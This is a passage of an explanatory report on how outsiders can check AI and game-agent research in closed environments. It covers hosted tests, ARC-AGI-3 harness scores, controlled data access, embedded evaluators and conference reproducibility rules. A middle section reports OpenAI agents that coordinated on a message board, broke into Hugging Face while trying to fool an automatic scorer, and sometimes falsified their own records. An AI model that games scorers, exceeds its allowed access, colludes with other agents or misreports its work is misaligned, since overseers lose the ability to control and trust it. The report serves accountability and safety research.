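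Yue and colleagues offered less. They posted videos of their agent and planned to let people try it at a conference, but didn't announce a release of its weights or of the recordings from their paid players. They also evaluated the agent mostly qualitatively, reporting that it played at roughly the level of a human novice. Conference visitors could judge that claim informally but couldn't measure the agent's skill.

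Two other projects, NitroGen and Open-P2P, are called open in their titles or names. Jiang and colleagues list NitroGen as covering human play from more than 1,000 games, without task goals or internal game state. Their comparison of datasets doesn't list whether outsiders can download the recordings or the weights. "Open" could mean weights without data, or action labels without the videos they describe, and each allows different checks. The clearest sign of a real release is that another group has used it, as Guo and colleagues did with the VPT recordings.

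The table compares the substitutes. All of them assume that the owner publishes results from every run or explains how they chose the sample.

| What the owner publishes | Score claims | Alignment claims | What outsiders still can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal traces | Published runs, if outsiders have the same deterministic environment | The agent's side, on the same condition | Anything at all if the game is closed; whether the agent chose the actions |
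| Full traces with internal state | Published runs | The agent's side, or both sides if human traces are included | How the agent behaves in new situations |
| Video | Any score visible on screen | Impressions only | Exact actions and hidden values |
| A table of measurements for each game | Averages and variation | Averages and variation for agents and people | Whether the measurements are correct |
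| Feature code | Little by itself | The definitions; the results too, if traces are available | Whether the code works correctly on real games, without traces |
| Trained weights and the code to run them | Full test, if outsiders have the environment | The agent's side, with the environment and feature code | Live play, if the game is closed |
| A sample of human play | Little | Common, short behaviours, if the sample is random | Rare behaviours and habits over a whole match |
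| A packaged build | Full test with the weights; otherwise a test with a retrained agent | The agent's side, if the build exposes the necessary state | Hidden rules; how people play |
| A rewritten game | The training method, but not the original score | New agents, in situations researchers design | The original agent in the original game |
| Human play recorded for research | Human scores for comparison | Full comparison in the same game, with an agent and feature code | How people play a different game |

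## Can independent checks work without public release?

An owner who won't publish a game, its recordings or a trained model can still let outsiders check claims about them. The owner can run other people's agents on a hidden game, lend the data to approved researchers, or invite investigators into the company.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | What the owner or host controls | Who decides what to publish |
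|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted evaluation | Scores, and sometimes recordings of the runs | The test and how it runs | The host |
| Controlled access | The data, under a signed agreement | Who may use the data, and for what | Usually the researcher |
| Investigation inside a laboratory | Whatever the company lets the investigators see | The evidence, before and after the visit | Depends on the contract |

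Readers have more reason to trust a check if the checker doesn't depend on the owner, can publish an unwelcome result and has seen most of the relevant evidence. It also helps if a second team can repeat the work.

### Running agents on hidden games

Game-AI competitions have long used hosted evaluation. The organisers publish an interface that specifies what a game sends to an agent and which actions it accepts. Entrants submit code for an agent that uses this interface, and the organisers run it and publish the scores. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues give the General Video Game AI competition as an example. Entrants can't exaggerate their results, because the organisers produce them. But a second run may give a different score, because many agents make random choices and nobody fixes the random seeds. The organisers could also publish minimal traces, which anyone with the games could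 replay without the agents' code.

A competition like this would solve only part of the problem with *Bleeding Edge*. It would let outsiders test their own agents in Ninja Theory's game, but to check Sharma and colleagues' findings, they need to test Microsoft's agent under conditions they choose. The studio could run those tests for them. An outsider might ask for the same one-minute runs but with teammates who respond, or send a program that measures time alone differently, and the studio would return the results. It would have to publish every request and result so that it couldn't quietly drop the unfavourable ones.

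Researchers can also build the hidden games themselves, without involving the owners. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. People played each version and told the model what to fix. The researchers list copyright and the privacy of players' data among their reasons for not using the original games.

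The study recruited 106 people. Each person played ten of the games for two minutes each, which gave about 11 human sessions per game. Seven AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median, though newer models may do much better.

Ying and colleagues publish 10% of the games, along with the human play data, and keep the rest as a private test set. Outsiders can therefore recompute the human scores on ten games and run any model on them, but they can't recompute the 8.5%. The overall score is a geometric mean, which makes it sensitive to the number of games a model fails completely. Suppose a model gets the minimum score of 1 on 35 of the 100 games and 25 on the others, where 100 is the human median. Its overall score is

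$$1^{0.35}\times25^{0.65}\approx8.1$$

which is close to the reported result. If only two of the ten public games are among those it fails, an outsider will get 13. If five are, the outsider will get 5. Ying and colleagues report that the public games are similar to the full set in difficulty and in how well models do, but only someone with the private games can confirm this.

### Why hosts keep tests secret, and what it costs

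A model that saw a test during training may score well because it memorized the answers. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so a host usually can't search it for the test. The obvious precaution is to keep the test private.

Keeping a test private also means that fewer people can spot mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its largely private set of mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. Publishing a small part of a test gives outsiders only a limited idea of its quality. If a quarter of AI GameStore's 100 games were faulty, there would still be about a 5% chance that ten games chosen at random were all sound.

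The hidden games also cannot be kept fully secret from a company that runs the tested model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra. The host has to send the games to those servers, one screen at a time, and trust the company not to train on them.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 its organiser, ARC Prize, published two scores for Astra on the same "semi-private" games, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

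The difference came mainly from the *harness*, the software that passes the game's observations to the model and returns its actions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model chooses which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning across requests and condenses long conversations.

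The two headline scores also used different reasoning-effort settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter.

The Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies' models, while the adapter shows what Astra can do with the tools its developer intended. Problems arise when people compare scores across the two. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

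OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness before Astra came out. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solves all six levels of one game with the company's own harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the objection was reasonable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with the harness used.

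ARC Prize publishes its testing code, so anyone can see how the harnesses differ and try both on the public games. If the code had also been secret, outsiders could not have told whether the low scores came from the model or the harness. A host can therefore hide the games to protect a test and still let others examine the rest of the method.

But only ARC Prize can repeat the official result, and even it can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A score also covers only the conditions of the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to make such results informative about other settings.

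### Lending data to approved researchers

Medicine has a well-established way to share records that are too sensitive to post online. MIMIC is a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Its managers have removed the patients' names, but the records are detailed enough that someone might still recognise a patient. To get access, researchers take a course on research with human data and sign an agreement not to share the records or try to identify anyone. They can then download the data. If they publish results, the agreement also requires them to release their analysis code.

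Researchers have used MIMIC to train policies that recommend treatments, such as doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A second team can apply for the same records, repeat the analysis and say publicly if the first team was wrong. This is close to the best repeatability possible without public release.

MIMIC provides human data but no environment, so researchers can't try a new policy on the same patients. They have to use off-policy evaluation, which becomes unreliable when the policy often disagrees with what the doctors did. A game studio could support better checks by letting an approved researcher use the game as well as the recordings.

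No commercial studio is widely known to run a scheme like MIMIC's. Among the main cases in game AI, the closest is Meta's sharing of private Diplomacy games with Wongkamjan and colleagues. The researchers who used the *Bleeding Edge* recordings worked for the studio's parent company.

An approved researcher could work on the studio's computers, so the recordings wouldn't have to leave them. The researcher could make the missing one-minute comparison between people and the *Bleeding Edge* agent and take away only a table of results. The studio would need to check the table for personal details, but it shouldn't have a say in the conclusions. Ideally, someone outside the studio would choose among the applicants, since the studio could otherwise turn down its critics.

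### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to investigate.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the two groups' report, finds that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that could not be completed as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page account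 on the same day. METR did not see that account in advance and was not tasked with confirming it.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. It also set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, although its agents compromised more of the company's systems after that date. The questions did not cover whether similar incidents had happened before or how training had produced the behaviour.

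OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A set chosen this way can show how agents carried out the attack, but it will exaggerate how many took part. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added transcripts from every agent that matched a simple search for use of the message board, for a final set of about 1,300. To test how complete the set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

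The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which is more than outsiders usually get. But OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could describe what it did but couldn't change the task and see whether it behaved differently. They also estimate that in over 7% of the transcripts an agent had deliberately falsified part of the record, though all the cases they found were small experiments and easy to notice.

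There was also far too much to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that made up the other 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysts made mistakes that people did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

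OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR acknowledges that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

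Commenters on the web forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One argued that a report can't be independent if OpenAI can edit it and refuse access next time. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return for more data. The report includes findings that embarrass OpenAI, so the company did not suppress everything unwelcome. But it did decide which questions the investigators could ask, and that may matter more than the redactions.

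Outsiders soon found evidence of activity beyond the investigation's scope. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Nightingale collective searched public web pages for traces of AI agents. The group found what they believe was a separate set of OpenAI's agents, active on sites that included a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher. OpenAI had not disclosed this activity. The researchers didn't need the company's permission, and others can check any pages that are still online. But the researchers couldn't see the agents' instructions and had to infer that the agents were OpenAI's.

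Nobody can repeat METR's investigation from public material. OpenAI could let a second team analyse the same transcripts, ideally with another company's model, to see whether the team reaches the same figures. That would be a good test of the AI analysts' work, but it would not show what the research model would have done on a different task.

Reproducing the incident with the public version of ExploitGym would also mean testing agents in a different environment from OpenAI's. The agents in the incident believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. According to one of the LessWrong comments, the public code includes such a check, but METR understands that OpenAI had not used it.

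METR wants investigations like this to become routine. It proposes that companies log such incidents and have independent researchers study the most serious ones, including how training may have caused them (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### From visitors to embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

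Evaluators' right to publish soon became a point of dispute. Amodei had said that they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports.

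The terms of the first arrangements vary a lot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that METR and Redwood ran at OpenAI over the summer. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives the terms Anthropic later agreed with METR. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

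| Arrangement | Outside staff | What the company can keep out of the public report | Can the evaluators disclose that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood: Hugging Face attack | Three, for six days | Any non-public information | Yes, in general terms |
| METR and Redwood: pilot on OpenAI's monitoring system | Two, escorted, over three weeks | Everything but a broad summary, and sensitive details within that | No |
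| METR at Anthropic | Six, with employee-level access | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Yes, and they can say whether they agree |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six, for four months | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed | Yes |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

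An evaluator with good publication terms can still depend financially on the company it assesses. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR usually refuses payment, which avoids the most direct conflict, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

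Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Anthropic has been more helpful, encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

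Six people can examine only a small part of what a large laboratory does. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* predicts that such a team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. This is a serious problem for general assurances that a company is safe, but it matters much less for checking one published result.

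METR, for example, might retrain Anthropic's model without the exploits to test whether reward hacking caused its wider misalignment. It could then publish the misalignment rates without releasing the model or the tasks. METR may not have the time or computing power for this, since its stated job is to assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

Apollo's work at OpenAI is closer to such a test. Apollo will assess several claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. OpenAI has agreed to provide saved copies of models from different points in training, some of the training data, and the computing power for Apollo to run its own tests. Apollo could therefore test explanations that METR could not, because METR had only transcripts of the main model. Another team could repeat the work only if OpenAI kept the same copies and granted access again.

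## What do conferences and journals require, and does sharing help others reproduce results?

Few papers will get an inside investigation like the one Apollo agreed with OpenAI. For most, the only outsiders who can ask for evidence before publication are the conference or journal's editors and reviewers. The main machine-learning venues accept studies set in closed games if the authors explain how others could test the work. Sharing code seems to make results easier to repeat, but researchers know much less about the effect of a missing environment.

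### The main track at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist. Authors must state whether the paper contains everything needed to reproduce its main results, and whether the code and data are public. They may answer no to the second question, and NeurIPS lists proprietary code as an acceptable reason. Reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

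Every paper must still offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", such as detailed instructions, access to a hosted model or a copy of the trained weights. The owner of a closed model may limit access, for example to registered users, but other researchers should have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

These options suit language models better than game-playing agents. Anyone who can query a hosted language model can repeat a test of its answers with the same questions. The jumppad agent's weights would be of little use without the game *Bleeding Edge*. For a new algorithm, NeurIPS asks only that the paper make clear how to reproduce it, so Jelley and colleagues could still meet the requirement by describing their training procedure. Other teams could then try the procedure in another game, but nobody could check the 56% and 89% success rates.

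The conference handbook also makes an exception that covers many closed environments. Code should ideally run on its own, but NeurIPS allows it to depend on non-free software, such as a commercial simulator, if that software doesn't contain the algorithm the paper claims as its contribution. This makes sense for a product like MuJoCo before 2021, since anyone willing to pay for a licence could run the experiment. But the exception doesn't distinguish such products from software that isn't for sale, like the research version of *Bleeding Edge*. None of the checklist's 16 questions deals with the game or simulator separately, so authors never have to state who can obtain it and on what terms.

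The rules on human data do more to protect the people recorded than to help others check the results. NeurIPS applies its ethics code to companies' internal datasets as well as public ones. Authors who create a dataset about real people should get those people's explicit consent or explain why they couldn't, limit identifying details, and report how well the data represents the intended population. Researchers at a game studio could do all this without sharing any recorded matches.

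Reviewers don't have to test what authors write or open the supplementary files, where authors submit their code. However, NeurIPS publishes the checklist answers with each accepted paper, so readers can at least see what the authors said they were withholding.

### Stricter rules for new environments and datasets

NeurIPS has different rules for papers whose main contribution is an environment. Researchers can submit new reinforcement-learning environments to its Evaluations and Datasets track, but they must include working code that reviewers can open without asking for permission, and they must make that code public by the deadline for the final version. If reviewers can't open the code, the conference can reject the paper without a full review.

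The track also lets authors screen users only when this serves the public good, as with sensitive medical records (NeurIPS, 2026). The screening must be quick, open to a large section of the public and likely to last for many years. NeurIPS gives PhysioNet, the site that distributes the MIMIC hospital records, as a good example, and rules out using a data transfer agreement to shield data. A studio that shared recordings only with chosen partners would therefore fail, though one that ran a scheme like MIMIC's to protect its players might pass.

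Authors may keep part of a test private to prevent models from training on it, provided the public part is the main contribution. For a benchmark such as AI GameStore, which has 10 public games and 90 hidden ones, the 10 public games would have to be the main contribution.

The largest *Bleeding Edge* dataset would also exceed the standard limits of the four hosting sites that NeurIPS prefers, which range from 200 gigabytes to one terabyte per dataset. The full recordings take up about 30.7 terabytes, and the compressed version takes up roughly 1.3 terabytes. Authors can request more space or host the data themselves. For any dataset over four gigabytes, they must provide a small sample and explain how they made it, which would help outsiders spot the selection problems that arise when clips are chosen for being interesting. Authors must also describe how they collected the data, its known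 biases and any personal information in it.

These rules don't apply to every study that uses a closed game. Even in this track, NeurIPS doesn't require code for an analysis that introduces no new software. Authors choose a track according to their main contribution, so a company could present its work as a new training method and submit it to the main track. A new benchmark is useless if others can't run it, so it makes sense to require that they can. A claim about how an agent behaves in a closed game depends on that game just as much, but authors in the main track can keep the game private.

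### Other conferences and *Nature*

Many venues have similar rules, partly through copying. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, based its 2024 guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist. ICLR encourages but doesn't require a reproducibility statement. IJCAI, a general AI conference, accepts in its 2026 guidelines that full reproducibility "cannot always be ensured". One of its examples is a program's running time on particular hardware that authors can't share with every reader.

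MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, comes closer to testing the work itself. After papers are accepted, a separate committee examines their software and awards badges under a scheme from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the ACM scheme lets authors show proprietary material to reviewers without publishing it. A studio could therefore let evaluators run a closed game on its own computers. But because papers are accepted before this check, one can appear even if nobody outside the company has run the game.

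*Nature* requires authors to share data, code and materials but allows restrictions if they disclose them. Under this policy, it published the WHAM paper without the game or most of the recordings. It had earlier published Google's chip-placement results without the TPU designs. Readers of either paper can find out that something is missing but can't repeat the main experiments.

### Where the checklist came from

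The NeurIPS checklist began as a response to problems that were especially obvious in reinforcement learning. Joelle Pineau, who introduced it, had worked with Henderson on how much results vary between random seeds and codebases. In 2019, NeurIPS adopted her checklist along with a code submission policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers.

A later version, the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, reflects Henderson's findings. Authors must give the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range of settings they tried, how they chose among them, and the variation in their results as well as the average. These details make it harder to present one lucky run as typical. They are also useful when the game is closed, because its owner can report all of them without releasing anything.

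Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) reports that about 75% of accepted papers at NeurIPS 2019 included code in their final versions, up from about half the year before. The checklist may have contributed, but the code policy took effect at the same time and sharing code was already becoming more common, so the increase doesn't measure the checklist's effect alone.

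The volunteer challenge has since become more formal. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces a separate conference track for reproducibility work. Authors must first have their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and NeurIPS strongly recommends that they archive their code permanently. The track gives researchers a better reason to spend months repeating someone else's experiment. They will probably choose experiments they can run, though, so papers about closed games may get less scrutiny than papers about open ones.

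### Shared human data and laboratory policies

Other proposals would change what researchers share. Zhang and colleagues suggest public benchmark datasets of human guidance, partly because collecting such data is expensive. These datasets could include demonstrations and records of where people look while they play. Ruohan Zhang and others had already collected eye movements and actions from people playing Atari games. In one set of experiments, adding a model of human gaze to behavioural cloning raised average scores by 198%. With a shared dataset, different teams can test such methods on data from the same people.

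Unlike a shared file, a published rule can also be used to judge new attempts by an agent that is still learning. Anyone with a suitable game could apply Jelley and colleagues' preference rule, which favours the chosen jumppad and then the shorter run, at every stage of training. Rules like this work only for preferences that someone can write down precisely, not for judgements such as "this looks natural".

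Some laboratories set themselves stricter standards than the conferences do. *Our Policy for Reproducibility & Transparency in Research*, from a group at the University of Edinburgh, requires every published paper to include the experimental settings, the data, and the code for both algorithms and environments. The group stores its data with a university service that freezes each collection and gives it a permanent address, so nobody can quietly change the results later.

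The group's reasons are partly self-interested. Other researchers are more likely to use a method if its code is available, and less likely to blame the method for faults in their own version. Releasing the results as well as the code lets others run their own statistical tests. But taken literally, the policy would stop the group from publishing a study in a game it had no right to distribute. The policy is easier to follow for a university group, which can choose open games, than for Ninja Theory or EA, whose researchers want to improve a particular product.

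### How much difference does shared code make?

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen and his colleagues tested whether sharing helps by trying to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies, using the original materials when they could get them. They dropped eight because they couldn't obtain the necessary data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, they fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five.

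Reproduction attempts at least partly succeeded for 6 of the 7 studies (86%) that shared both code and data, but for only 5 of the 15 (33%) that shared data alone. If sharing code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 3% of the time. The benefit is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain, since one more failure among the seven would have lowered 86% to 71%.

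Gundersen and colleagues found that even poorly documented or incomplete code was useful, while poorly documented data often led to failed reproductions. Researchers are probably wrong to withhold code because it is untidy.

The eight studies that the team dropped may be the most important ones for closed environments. Counting them as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50% to 37%. The comparison between 86% and 33% leaves them out, so it shows the value of code when the other materials are available but can't show how much a missing game hinders reproduction.

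A successful rerun also doesn't prove that the original claim was right, because rerunning shared code repeats any mistakes in it. For example, anyone who reran the Atari program with the longer episode limit would get the same inflated score on Atlantis.

An older study avoided this problem by not using the authors' code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff analysed his attempts to write his own versions of the methods in 255 papers, and reported success with 63.5% of them. He was more likely to succeed with papers that were easy to read or listed their settings, but he did about as well with papers that had no pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language) as with those that had detailed pseudocode. When he wrote to authors for help, he succeeded with about 85% of the papers whose authors replied and only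 about 4% of the others. Some authors may have ignored him because their results were weak, but answering questions takes little effort and reveals no player's data.

One objection to Gundersen's results is that authors who share code may be more careful in general, which would make their results easier to repeat even if nobody opened the code. If so, Raff should have done better with papers whose authors had released code, but he found no significant link. This is only modest evidence against the objection, because Raff was one person working on papers he had chosen over many years, and most of the papers appeared before conferences began to encourage sharing. Studies that share code might also differ in other ways, such as needing less computing power.

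Neither study separates the effect of a missing environment from that of missing code. The rebuilds of closed systems don't either, because Sisask and colleagues lacked both Apple's simulator and its training code. A proper test would start with a newly written game that no participant had seen and an agent trained to play it. One group of teams would get the paper, the game and the training code. A second group would get everything except the code, and a third would get everything except the game, which they would have to rebuild from the description. Reliably detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 50% would take about 40 independent attempts per group. That would be expensive, which may be why such studies are rare.

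### Should venues insist on more?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that NeurIPS should demand more evidence for safety claims about the most capable general-purpose models. They think current practice is backwards. Researchers can usually rerun a routine image-classification test, but a company may announce that its model is safe enough to release without showing outsiders the test questions or the scoring rules. Under their proposal, authors would list each safety claim, state exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

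| Disclosure | When it applies | What the authors can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Release wouldn't materially increase misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | The full claim |
| Controlled | Release would create a material risk, but independent experts can examine the evidence in confidence | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Not even confidential review is possible | Background information only, not that a model is safe enough to release |

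Anthropic's reward-hacking study would probably fall under these rules, because it makes claims about remedies for misalignment. Anthropic would have to let outside experts examine its training environments and models in confidence. If it refused, it could still describe the remedies but couldn't present the study as evidence that they were adequate. The *Bleeding Edge* and goalkeeper agents would be exempt because they aren't general-purpose models.

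For the most sensitive claims, Vishwarupe and colleagues want a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI safety institutes. Members couldn't review a company they had worked with in the previous five years. The panel would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate, and a pilot would cover at most five papers per conference. This would give readers more information than the current checklist does, but the panel would inspect files, not repeat the experiments.

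The proposal is less clear about commercial secrets. Its table doesn't list commercial value among the risks that justify controlled disclosure, but Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a single expert review "proprietary but non-hazardous evaluation pipelines" in confidence. If that exception covered training environments, a supplier could protect its product and still have an expert check the result.

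Stricter rules might also lead companies to stop submitting papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies already combine public reports with confidential access for outsiders, and that they submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. They add that readers can learn something about a company's claim from its refusal to allow even confidential review. Their reply is reasonable for a company that wants to influence regulators, though such a company can also publish its own reports, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. It is much less convincing for a game studio such as EA, which can sell a better goalkeeper without publishing a paper about it.

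*Nature*'s editors have defended a more flexible approach for a similar reason. In May 2024 the journal published AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, without its code. Hundreds of researchers objected in an open letter. In the editorial *AlphaFold3 — why did Nature publish it without its code?*, the editors replied that the private sector funds most of the world's research and development and that many of its results never reach a peer-reviewed journal. They wanted journals to work with companies to publish more of this research.

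Google DeepMind released the code that November and let academics apply for the trained weights. Supporters of flexibility can argue that openness followed publication. Critics can answer that outsiders had to wait six months and that the release might not have happened without the protest. Google DeepMind was free to release its own program, but researchers who use a studio's game may have no right to share it.

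Nobody seems to have measured how many company submissions a stricter rule would deter. NeurIPS could find out by applying one to a limited group of papers and comparing the number of company submissions before and after.

Banning papers that rely on closed games would probably do more harm than good. Readers would not have seen Sharma and colleagues' unflattering results, and Microsoft would have had no more reason to release the game. Conferences and journals could instead require the parts that are easy to share. For Sharma and colleagues, these would include the Python routines that define fighting and fleeing, and perhaps the roughly 41-megabyte file of positions and health values from the agent's runs, if it didn't expose players' matches. Few companies would abandon a paper to avoid sharing such a small file. Authors would have to explain why they withheld each item, and reviewers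 could ask them to weaken any claim that depended on it.
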